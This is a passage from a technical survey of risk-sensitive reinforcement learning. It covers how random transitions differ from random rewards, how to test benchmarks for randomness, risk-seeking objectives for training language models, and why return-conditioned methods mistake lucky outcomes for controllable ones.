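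This makes it possible to test every policy on the same random numbers. The method draws a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers, and scores each policy by its average return over them. The score is a deterministic function of the policy, so any standard optimiser can handle it. For tasks with two actions, Ng and Jordan give a bound on the number of scenarios needed, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of states. It does require a simple enough class of policies, because a very flexible policy could fit the particular numbers drawn and so depend on the noise without observing it.

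The rewriting fails if the planner can see ξ. Suppose the agent must now bet on heads or tails before the coin lands, and a correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one nothing. Either bet averages 5 and has an entropic value of 1.4 at β = −0.5. A planner that draws the coin first and then looks for the best action finds a winning bet every time, so it assigns betting a value of 10 with no risk. If the agent could take a sure 6 instead of betting, this planner would turn it down and then average 5.

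In general, a planner that optimises separately for each noise sequence gets an upper bound on the true value:

$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[G(\pi,\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}G(a_1,\dots,a_T,\xi)\Big]$$

Here G is the return, which depends only on the noise and the agent's actions. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) calls this approach "determinization in hindsight" and gives the same bound. The bound holds for CVaR and the entropic value as well as for the mean, because for every noise sequence, a planner that sees the sequence in advance gets at least as high a return as any policy that doesn't.

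How far the bound lies above the true value depends on the task. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sailor who must choose a route before knowing the wind. With an east wind (probability 0.49), route 1 takes 100 and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. Route 2 is better, averaging 26.5 against 74.5. A sailor who knew the wind in advance would average 26.0, so the bound is off by only half a unit. But route 1 is faster 51% of the time, so an agent that copied the choice that is most often best in hindsight would pick it.

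Sinclair and colleagues avoid this by averaging each action's hindsight values over many noise sequences before comparing actions. They call the remaining error hindsight bias and prove that it is small in many resource-management problems. In tests with real data from a cloud provider, their method placed virtual machines on servers 0.1% to 5% better than the heuristics in use. Planning with visible noise can therefore be a useful approximation, although these results concern only average returns.

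In other tasks the bound is almost meaningless. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (Merlis, 2024) describes a chain of states in which the agent has A actions: one stays put, and the others may move it forward. Each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 1/A, and a failure rules out any reward. With three actions and ten moves to make, an ordinary agent has a 1 in 59,049 chance of reaching the end. An agent that sees the outcomes beforehand stays put until it sees that an action will move it forward. If the outcomes of the two forward actions are independent, it reaches the end in 18 steps on average.

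The transition probabilities alone don't determine the size of the error. In the betting example, each bet wins with probability ½. If one coin decides both bets, with one winning on heads and the other on tails, a planner that sees the noise expects 10. If each bet has its own independent coin, at least one bet wins 75% of the time, and the planner expects 7.5. If both bets win on heads of the same coin, it expects 5, which is correct. All three rules h produce the same transition probabilities, and an agent that can't see the noise would average 5 in each case.

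Sometimes the agent does know ξ. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* gives the example of drivers who get traffic information before choosing a road. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a planner observes the result of one command and must then find the command that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance, such as the same current acting on a boat. A planner that knew the disturbance succeeded every time, while one that knew the true dynamics but had not seen the outcome succeeded in 14–23% of cases. A planner can legitimately use its knowledge of the disturbance to retry in the same current, but not to forecast a trip in a new one.

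### Treating a whole plan as one gamble

If an agent fixes all its actions in advance, the plan has a single distribution of returns, and any risk measure can score it. The score is exact for that plan, but it doesn't measure what the agent could achieve by reacting to what happens.

In the key game, a plan that fixes either key in advance pays 10 or 0 and averages 5. The best plan for a risk-neutral or risk-averse agent is therefore to take the safe 6, although an agent that looks at the room gets 10 for certain. A risk-seeking planner with β = 0.1 values a fixed key at 6.2, more than the safe 6, so it gambles on a key for the 10 it could have had without risk.

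The key game and the betting example have the same prizes and the same coin, and differ in whether the coin lands before or after the agent chooses. (The bets come without the safe option here.)

| | Best closed-loop policy | Best fixed plan | Planner that sees the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys: the coin lands first | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Bets: the agent chooses first | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The true value lies between the other two. A fixed plan is one possible policy, so the best plan can't do better than the best policy, and the best policy can't do better than a planner that knows the noise. If the two outer values are close, neither rewriting can be far from the true value.

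Replanning after every step only partly solves the problem. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 7 instead of entering the key game. A planner that scores fixed plans values the game at 6, so it takes the 7. It would have got 10 by entering and replanning after seeing the room, but its score for entering didn't account for replanning.

The same loss occurs when an agent has advance information. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can see several steps of outcomes before acting. Even these agents should choose one action at a time, because new information arrives at each step and a fixed sequence can't use it. Choosing optimally in this way is NP-hard if the agent sees two or more steps ahead, so it is tempting to commit to blocks of actions instead. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step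 Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate planner that revises its choice at every step. It substantially outperformed a block-based planner on a benchmark for managing energy storage at a wind farm.

### Moving random rewards into the state

The reverse conversion, from random rewards to random transitions, is always possible when there are finitely many states, actions and reward values. Ma and Yu (2018) call it a state-augmentation transformation. It works as follows:

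1. Replace each state with a record (x, a, y, j) of the last step: the previous state x, the action a, the current state y and the reward j.
2. Pay j as the reward in that record. It is now a fixed number, because the record already contains it.
3. When the agent takes a new action a′, move to the record (y, a′, y′, j′) with the probability that the original task would have led to y′ and paid j′.
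4. Add a special starting state for each original state, with a reward of zero, since no step has happened yet.
5. Let the policy choose its action from y alone, as it did before.

Suppose a road always leads to work but charges a random toll of 1 or 5. The conversion splits being at work into two states, one for each toll. The toll in each state is fixed, and the driver reaches one of the two at random.

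In the proof, Ma and Yu match every possible history of the original task with a history of records and show by induction that the two have the same probability. The probability of the first record is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the action, the next state and the reward, as in the original task. Every further step multiplies both probabilities by the same factors. Rewards arrive one step late in the converted task, so with discounting the conversion divides each reward by γ. Ma and Yu note that the conversion also works for nested risk measures, because it preserves the whole sequence of rewards.

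The conversion lets methods that require fixed rewards handle random ones. Ma and Yu use it to apply a formula for the variance of the return to a version of the shop that runs forever, with a storage fee and a discount factor of 0.95. They then approximate the distribution of returns with a normal curve and compare the curve with simulations. The largest gap between the approximate and simulated cumulative probabilities was 0.012 with the conversion and 0.145 with averaged rewards.

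The conversion makes the state space much larger. With |S| states, |A| actions and |J| possible rewards, there can be up to |S|²|A||J| + |S| new states. For the two-day shop, this is 192 instead of 3, although at most 17 of them can occur. Ma (2019), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, reduces the number by merging records that share the same current state and reward, which is exact once the policy is fixed. Ma also notes that the conversion can break methods that rely on a process returning to all of its states.

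Rewriting random rewards as random transitions is safe because it only adds information, which the policy can ignore. Rewriting transitions as rewards removes information that the agent may need. Because random rewards can be rewritten as transitions, a task that formally has random transitions may have only random rewards.

### When the rewriting is exact

A random transition is equivalent to a random reward when the next state changes only the amount the agent will receive, and neither its best later actions nor the risk that remains. More precisely, suppose that the same later policy is best from every possible next state, and that under this policy the remaining return from s′ has the form

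$$G'=c(s')+W$$

where c(s′) is a fixed amount for each next state, and W is noise with the same distribution whichever state comes next. The planner can then pay r + γc(s′) as a random reward and always continue from one common state in which the remaining return is W. This preserves the entire distribution of returns, so it is exact for any static risk measure. For CVaR and target probabilities, the best later actions may depend on the reward so far, so the agent must still be able to see how much it received.

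The closed bridge meets this condition if the driver has no further choices and the two remaining travel times are fixed at 2 and 12 units. The closure is then equivalent to a random toll of 0 or 10 units on a trip that otherwise takes 2. The single coin flip that fixes ten payments also meets the condition, as long as the agent can't stop early. If it can stop, the best later actions differ between the two roads and the condition fails, as it does in the key game.

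Next states can differ in how much risk remains, even if the agent has no choices left. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a sure 5 or to an even gamble between 0 and 10. Both have a mean of 5, so replacing each with its mean gives a certain 5, but the actual return has a variance of 12.5. If the agent maximises the entropic value, the planner can instead use each next state's entropic value as the reward. At β = −0.5, these values are 5 and 1.4. The result is exact for that β, but not for CVaR, the variance or any other β.

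## Checking whether a task or benchmark has random transitions

Most papers define their tasks with transition probabilities, but those probabilities may all be 0 or 1, so the written definition often doesn't show whether transitions are random. Anyone who can run the task can check by replaying the same actions from the same state and comparing the resulting states.

### The replay test

1. Save the full state of the environment at a moment the agent actually reaches, including anything the agent can't see, such as velocities and timers.
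2. Fix a list of actions. Using a list instead of a policy keeps the agent's own sampling out of the result.
3. Restore the saved state, give the environment a fresh random seed and play the list. Repeat this many times.
4. At each step, compare the next states across runs.
5. Compare the rewards separately, and only among runs that passed through the same states.

The task has reward noise if the states match but the rewards differ, and transition noise if the states differ. In the second case, the rewards may differ too, but only because the states do. The can-collecting robot always loses 3 when its battery runs out and never otherwise, so step 5 would show no noise in the reward itself.

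It is easy to forget to set a fresh seed after restoring a saved state. Many simulators save their random number generator with the state, so without a new seed, a restored run repeats the same noise and a random task looks deterministic. PEGASUS deliberately makes transitions deterministic in the same way, by including the future random numbers in the state.

An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring in n replays, so it takes about 3/p replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it. That means 19 replays for a 15% event and about 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand event. The event may also be possible only in a few places, so the saved states should come from throughout typical episodes. In physics simulations, tiny rounding differences can grow over a long replay, and comparing states after a single step helps distinguish them from real randomness.

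Matching states don't guarantee that the reward noise is independent. If an agent can't see which road it is on, a step-by-step comparison can't distinguish a task where one coin flip sets all ten payments from a task with ten independent payments. One can tell them apart by comparing the sum of the individual rewards' variances with the variance of the total reward.

Differing states, in turn, may not matter. A flickering background changes the state without changing what the agent can earn. To check, one can continue m episodes from each next state under the agent's policy and average their returns. Without discounting, these averages vary for two reasons:

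$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{averages})=\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big)+\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G'\mid s')\big]$$

The first term is the real difference between next states, and the second is sampling error, which has to be subtracted. For the spider that always jumps from a distance of one, the real variance is 1, and with ten episodes per next state, the averages would have a variance of about 1.1. This check compares only means, so it would miss next states that differ only in how much risk remains. Finding that difference requires comparing the whole distributions.

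### Hidden state, random starts and other agents

The result also depends on what "the same state" means. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, split the variance of the next state, given an observation o and an action a, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid o}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid s,a)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{s\mid o}\big(\mathbb{E}[s'\mid s,a]\big)$$

The first part comes from chance in the environment, and the second from different true states s that can look the same to the agent. Restoring the full state measures only the first part. To measure the sum, one can restore only what the agent sees and let the rest of the state vary as it does in normal play.

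For example, a single frame of the Atari game Breakout shows where the ball is but not where it is going. If the ball is equally likely to move two pixels up or down, its next height has a variance of 4, although the game itself is deterministic. A second frame shows the direction and removes this variance. An agent that can't work out the hidden variable has to treat its effect as transition noise, but an agent with memory may be able to remove that noise. Some hidden variables are irrelevant. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and the clock in the game Boxing, the agent DreamerV3 scored 86.9, against 84.2 with everything visible.

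Barsainyan and colleagues describe Atari games, which are among the most widely used benchmarks, as deterministic or nearly so. Researchers have added randomness in several ways, but only some make transitions random. Starting with a random number of idle moves, or from a position that a human player reached, changes only the starting state. "Sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, do make transitions random. So does skipping a random number of frames. *STORI* adds its own random events. In one version of Breakout, a ball that hits a block has a 15% chance of bouncing off without destroying it or earning a reward. Performance on Breakout fell to 15% of its usual level with random events of this kind.

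A random starting state doesn't affect the replay test, because every run begins from the saved state. But some resets also randomly choose a value that stays fixed for the whole episode, such as the friction of the floor. If the agent can't observe that value, the value acts like the single coin flip that fixes ten payments.

Other agents count as part of the environment. An opponent that follows fixed rules will make the same moves in every replay, as long as its memory is restored too, while one that samples its moves adds randomness to the transitions. An opponent that learns changes the transition probabilities over time, so early replays will differ systematically from late ones.

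### When the task can't be reset

An experimenter can't return a factory or a patient to an earlier state to repeat a test. If several identical copies of a system exist, the experimenter can put them in the same state, give them the same actions, and compare the results. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from logs.

One approach is to find pairs of moments with the same action and nearly the same state, and take half the squared difference between their next states. In a deterministic task with smooth dynamics, this number shrinks to zero as the starting states get closer. If it levels off above zero, the value it levels off at estimates the noise variance. With many state variables, though, few pairs will be close enough.

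Another approach is to train a model to predict the next state and see whether its error on new data keeps falling as the training set grows. If the error stops falling, the cause may be noise, hidden state or a limit of the model. If adding earlier observations to the input reduces the error, at least part of it came from hidden state. Neither approach is as conclusive as a replay.

### Language models write their own transitions

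Under this test, language models that only write text have deterministic transitions. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is added to the text so far, as in Li's analysis. *Hista and Numca* (2026) gives this transition a probability of 1, with a reward only at the end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the whole response as a single action that ends the episode, which is also a deterministic transition.

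Replaying the same tokens from the same prompt always gives the same text. The reward can still be noisy, for instance if another model grades the text by sampling. If the scoring rule is deterministic, all the spread in returns for one prompt comes from how the model samples its tokens.

If each response has a fixed reward, the best policy for a single prompt is the same for every value of the risk parameter β, because the entropic value can't exceed the highest reward, and a model that always gives the best response attains it. So β affects only how training proceeds and what the model does before it reaches that optimum.

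Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use β for exactly this purpose. A pretrained model already strongly prefers certain solutions, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to reinforce those. This raises pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, but can lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Their objective uses a positive β to favor rare successes:

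$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response and r its reward. The entropic value applies to the responses within each prompt, and the outer average over prompts is neutral to risk. To optimise it, they modify GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of N responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The modified score for response i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

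$$A_i=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-1\right)$$

The first test of the objective was a choice between 100 arms with fixed rewards. The policy started out concentrated around an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm had a reward of 1. Ordinary training and training with β below 4 got stuck at 0.6, but policies with β of 4 or more found the best arm.

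Ordinary training can fail here because a step that raises the average reward can also make the best action less likely. Suppose a model gives an answer with reward 0.6 in 90% of cases, one with reward 0 in 9%, and the best answer, with reward 1, in 1%. The average reward is 0.55, so the 0.6 answer is slightly better than average. Because the model gives that answer so often, training boosts it by far the most, which lowers the probability of both other answers. With β = 4, the same step makes the best answer more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always has this effect, but that raising β beyond some point makes the improvement smaller.

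If answers are simply right or wrong, the change amounts to reweighting prompts by difficulty. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, show that the modified score equals the ordinary one multiplied by

$$c_\beta(\hat p)=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\beta\,(1-\hat p+\hat p\,e^{\beta})}$$

where p̂ is the fraction of the group's responses that are correct. At β = 2, a prompt with one correct response in 16 gets 2.3 times its usual weight, and a prompt with 15 correct gets less than half. The weight is unchanged at a solve rate of about 34%.

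Jiang and colleagues trained five open models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. They recommend β = 2 as a compromise between pass@1 and pass@32. The table lists averages over the six sets.

| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: risk-seeking | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
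| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

The two Qwen2.5 rows use DeepMath-103K, the larger of the training sets. The 7B model started solving some problems it had always failed, but also made occasional mistakes on problems it had always solved. Another method, built for pass@k, had a higher pass@32 on this model (51.0%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2%). With hundreds of responses per problem, two of the five models still did no better than before any reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these models started too far from the best policy.

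Yu and colleagues extend the method to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. The tokens the model fills in determine the next partly masked text, so the spread again comes from the model's own sampling. They make β depend on how much of the current block of text is still masked. For a 4-billion-parameter model, β falls linearly from 1.5 for a fully masked block towards 0.75 as the block fills up.

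With a similar schedule, a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, compared with 3.9% under GRPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains at pass@64 were 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and 10.0 on AIME 2025. A constant β of 1.5 came within 1.1 and 2.2 points of these results, respectively, so most of the benefit comes from risk-seeking rather than the schedule. Reversing the schedule lowered the score by about 5.6 points on each benchmark. The smaller differences are uncertain, because Yu and colleagues repeated the sampling but not the training, and used the test results to choose schedules and checkpoints. They also don't claim that their updates maximise an exact entropic value of the whole process, so the changing β is best understood as a training weight rather than a preference about risk.

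The terms "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" can also be confusing, because their meaning depends on which spread the risk measure covers. *RiskPO* (2025) applies its risk measure to the spread of rewards across problems and emphasises the low end, where the difficult problems are. Jiang and colleagues' risk-seeking objective applies to the spread among responses to one problem. Both methods give more weight to hard problems, although emphasising the low end sounds like the opposite of risk-seeking.

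Other work uses risk aversion to avoid bad responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on the CVaR of the return, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses CVaR, with the worst responses in the tail. A model can remove this kind of risk by no longer writing the bad responses, so it doesn't have to anticipate bad luck from the environment.

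### Tools and people

A rare success is worth finding if it can be repeated. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses the same entropic objective to search for a single excellent solution, such as very fast low-level code, and explicitly prioritizes the best outcome over the average. This makes sense when transitions are deterministic, because the same tokens will produce the same solution. If the success depended partly on a random transition, repeating the actions may fail.

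Zhang and colleagues write the next state as a random draw only once tool results, user messages and other feedback enter the state. Not all papers on agents that receive such feedback do the same. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) assumes a deterministic transition function even for tasks with many turns, and *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) defines each tool as a fixed function of the call. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) does use transition probabilities, for an environment that a language model simulates.

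Each assumption can be right for some tools. A calculator always returns the same result for the same input, and so does most code in a sealed environment. A web search may not, and a language model that samples its replies usually won't. One can test this by restoring the conversation and any files and databases behind the tools, then repeating the same calls. The test must bypass cached results, because training systems often cache tool outputs to save time, which makes the transitions deterministic during training but not when the model is in use.

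People can't be reset, because they remember the first conversation. Running the test on a simulated user avoids this problem, but it measures only how random the simulator is.

### Robot tests with noisy regions

Many tests of risk-averse methods use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Granados and Pacheco follow a design from *An Alternative to Variance* that leaves the physics deterministic and adds Gaussian noise to the reward when the robot is in a marked region. In a replay test, every run would follow the same path and only the rewards would differ.

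By the Gaussian correction, such noise is equivalent to a fixed penalty of −βσ²/2 per step in the region. The table lists this penalty for the risk-averse settings that Granados and Pacheco tried with their method, rsEAC. Here x is the robot's horizontal position.

| Task | Noisy region | Standard deviation | β | Charge per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | x above 0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
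| Swimmer | x above 0.5 | 10 | −0.05 to −0.0025 | 2.5 to 0.125 |
| HalfCheetah | x below −3 | 10 | −0.05 to −0.0025 | 2.5 to 0.125 |
| Ant | x above 0.5 | 7 | −0.05 to −0.0025 | 1.2 to 0.06 |

The penalty grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation. At β = −1, a standard deviation of 10 would give a penalty of 50 per step. That value of β was one of the settings available to R-AC, an earlier method in the same comparison.

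rsEAC mostly stayed out of the noisy regions and earned returns comparable to those of the other methods. It beat R-AC on all three of the larger robots. The agents had to discover the noise from sampled rewards, so the tests do show that a method can learn a risk correction with neural networks and remain stable. But an ordinary risk-neutral agent with the same fixed charge in its reward would face the same problem. Success therefore says nothing about whether a method can handle transition noise.

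The test is also easy in other ways. The three larger robots earn reward for speed in either direction, and the noise averages zero, so an agent can usually avoid the region by going the other way without losing much reward. Even slight risk aversion is enough to make it do this, so the test is a poor measure of whether the agent has the right amount.

The test also cannot distinguish the variance of single rewards from the variance of the return. Mean-variance policy iteration, one of the strongest competitors, penalises reward volatility, a per-step measure from Bisi and colleagues that misses correlations between steps. Independent noise has no such correlations. rsEAC performed about as well as mean-variance policy iteration overall and better on Ant.

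Some tests contain no randomness. Granados and Pacheco also trained agents with β between −1 and 1 on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The learned values were close to those of an ordinary risk-neutral method, which they expected because the task is deterministic. CartPole can reveal numerical problems, but it can't show whether an agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking.

### Tests with wind and slips

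A test of transition noise has to randomize where the agent's actions take it. Granados and Pacheco include one small example, a 10-by-10 grid where each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a random neighboring square. Every move gives a reward of −1, and falling off a cliff gives −10 and ends the episode. Agents with negative β took a longer path away from the cliff, while agents with positive β walked along its edge.

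The chance of slipping is the same everywhere on this grid, so you can't tell which regions are risky from the noise alone. No fixed penalty could replace the slips, because the right penalty varies from square to square and, as with the closed bridge, depends on the policy followed afterward.

Théate and Ernst use two toy worlds to test random rewards and random transitions separately. In "risky rewards", one goal gives a reward of about 0.3, and the other gives about 1 with probability 75% and about −1 otherwise. In "risky transitions", both goals give a reward of about 1 and each step before that gives about −0.3, but the short route runs against a wind that pushes the agent one square to the left half the time. Their risk-sensitive agent gives equal weight to the mean return and the 10th percentile of the return.

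| Test | Agent | Mean return | 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | Risk-neutral | 0.30 | −1.25 |
| Risky rewards | Risk-sensitive | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Risky transitions | Risk-neutral | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Risky transitions | Risk-sensitive | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Unlike the robots, the risk-sensitive agent has to give up some average return for safety in both tests. The wind test also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reward, so it doesn't test transition noise alone. But this noise is equally large on every step and independent of the wind, so it can't explain why the agent takes the longer route.

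## Methods that mistake lucky outcomes for controllable ones

Some reinforcement learning methods copy what the agent did in past episodes that went well. Repeating the actions of a good episode repeats its result if transitions are deterministic. But if transitions are random, some episodes went well only by luck, and repeating their actions may not repeat their results. This problem affects return conditioning, a way of planning called control as inference, and a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations.

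### How conditioning on success changes the transitions

Suppose a driver logs trips over a bridge that is open half the time. The driver arrives on time in 90% of trips when the bridge is open and 10% when it is closed, so the bridge is open in 90% of the on-time trips. Someone who studied only those trips would think the bridge is rarely closed.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. If the chance of success from here on depends only on the current state, then

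$$p(s'\mid s,a,\text{success})=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,P(\text{success}\mid s')}{\sum_{x}p(x\mid s,a)\,P(\text{success}\mid x)}$$

Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each next state by the chance of success from there, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1. If transitions are deterministic, the sum has only one term, so the next state's probability is still 1 after the division.

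Success doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose instead that an episode with return G counts as a success with a probability proportional to exp(βG), for some positive β. The chance of success from s′ is then proportional to the average of exp(βG′) over everything that may follow, which is exp(βV(s′)) if V is the entropic value. The conditioned probabilities are therefore

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[e^{\beta V(x)}\big]}$$

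This reweighting is called tilting. Its denominator is the expectation in the entropic Bellman equation, so the methods below that rely on tilted transitions are risk-seeking. With negative β, tilting instead exaggerates the probability of bad outcomes, and some methods use this deliberately to train cautious policies.

### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning turns reinforcement learning into a prediction problem. It is mostly used offline, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past episodes. A model learns to predict the logged action from the state and the return the episode went on to achieve. To act, the agent requests a high return, takes the action the model predicts, lowers the requested return by the reward it receives, and repeats.

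The best-known version is Decision Transformer (2021), which feeds the episode so far into a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. A later version, RvS, uses a much smaller and simpler network. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), RvS matches Decision Transformer on most datasets in a standard set of simulated robot tasks, which suggests that the conditioning matters more than the transformer.

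Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that return conditioning would learn from unlimited data:

$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=b(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_b\big(f(s)\mid s,a\big)}{P_b\big(f(s)\mid s\big)}$$

Here b is the policy that produced the log, f(s) is the return requested in state s, and P_b is the probability of achieving that return under b. The formula weights each action by how often it led to the requested return and doesn't use the action's average return.

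*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. Requesting a return of 100, the highest in the log, always selects the first action, even though its average return is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes high requests as favoring actions with a high upper tail rather than a high expectation.

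Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average return can fall short of the request:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\Big)H^2$$

- E[f(s₁)] is the requested return, averaged over starting states, and J(π_f) is the average return that the policy achieves.
- ε limits the randomness of the environment. In every state and for every action, the reward and next state take their usual values with probability at least 1 − ε.
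- α_f is a lower limit on how often the logged policy achieved the requested return from each starting state. (It has nothing to do with the α in CVaR.)
- H is the number of steps in an episode, with each reward between 0 and 1.

The bound also requires the requested return to fall at each step by exactly the reward received. If the environment is deterministic and the log contains the best achievable return, requesting that return gives an optimal policy, even if the starting state is random.

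But the guarantee weakens quickly as noise increases. For episodes of 100 steps and a requested return that 10% of logged episodes achieved, the bound on the shortfall is 120,000ε. The shortfall can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0008.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one-step examples to show that the dependence on ε and α_f is unavoidable. In one, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε, a bad action gives the same reward with probability ε, and the reward is otherwise 0. The policy that generated the logged data chose the good action only with probability ε.

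When ε = 0.1, wins with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the log, and wins with the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Because the two actions are equally common among wins, an agent that requests a return of 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Requesting 0, the only other return in the log, is worse, because the agent then picks the good action about 1% of the time and averages 0.11. In general, requesting 1 gives a regret, or shortfall from the best policy, of ½ − ε, so for small ε the regret is at least about ½ whichever return the agent requests.

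Only the rewards are noisy in these examples, so reward noise is enough to make return conditioning fail. An agent that maximises the entropic value can correct for independent reward noise one step at a time, but a return-conditioned model uses only the total return, which doesn't show how much was due to luck.

Return conditioning can also fail without any noise if the logged data contains no useful return to request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task of H steps in which requesting any return below H/2 favors the wrong first action. The logged policy earns a return above H/2 in at most one of every 10^(H/2) episodes, which is one in ten billion when H is 20. A method that learns values from single transitions avoids this problem because it needs data on each transition but not a whole good episode.

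### When copying successes is safe

In the example with ε = 0.1, the logged policy averaged only 0.18, so requesting a return of 1 gave a large improvement, though the result was still far below the optimum. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves more generally that if success is a yes-or-no outcome and the goal is to succeed as often as possible, copying the actions from successful episodes never lowers the success rate, even if transitions are random.

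The reason is that the copied policy contains only the action probabilities:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

Here π₀ is the logged policy. The chance of success after an action is an average over the real transition probabilities, so it includes the unlucky outcomes. Each action gains or loses probability according to its chance of success under π₀. The transitions in the successful episodes are skewed toward lucky outcomes, but the agent doesn't need to use them.

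Copying successes may improve the policy very little. In Russo's example, one arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the logged policy picks each equally often. The arms appear in almost the same proportions among successes as in the whole log, so the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo shows that the relative improvement at each state is at least the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the example with ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.78, exactly the relative improvement from 0.18 to 0.5. If the agent collected new episodes with its improved policy and copied the successes again, it would average 0.82.

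The harm comes from defining success as a high return when the goal is a high average return. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms. One reliably returns around 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. If success means exceeding a moderately high threshold, copying successes works very well, because the reliable arm nearly always exceeds it and the others often fall short. If the threshold is too high, the volatile arms exceed it more often than the reliable one, and the new policy does worse than the one that generated the data.

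One can avoid this problem by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The success rate is then the average rescaled return, so Russo's guarantee applies to that average. Suppose the log contains Yang and colleagues' two actions equally often. The long shot averages 0.01 after rescaling and the sure reward is 0.1, so the new policy picks the sure reward 10 times in 11. On the original scale, the average return rises from 5.5 to 9.2, whereas requesting a return of 100 would lower it to 1.

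Luck still affects which states appear in the training data. Successful episodes pass through lucky states more often than the new policy will, so a model trained on them is trained less on the states that follow bad luck. Russo's bound on the effect of training errors grows with this mismatch. There is no mismatch when transitions are deterministic, as they are for a language model that only writes text. Luck in the transitions therefore can't distort the results of fine-tuning such a model on its own correct answers, which is a common form of success conditioning.

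### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Changing the target that the policy is conditioned on can also fix return conditioning. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a high return usually changes them, but conditioning on the average return of the behavior shown in an episode does not, because that average doesn't depend on how lucky the episode was.

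Their simplest task is a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The log contains each action equally often, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 are lucky gambles. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because these proportions already assume an unlimited log.

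Their method, ESPER, works in three steps:

1. Sort the logged episodes into groups. One network assigns the groups, and a second uses them to predict the agent's actions, which encourages the groups to reflect different behavior. A third network tries to predict each next state from the history and the group. Training pushes the first network to make the third one's predictions worse, so that the groups carry no information about luck.
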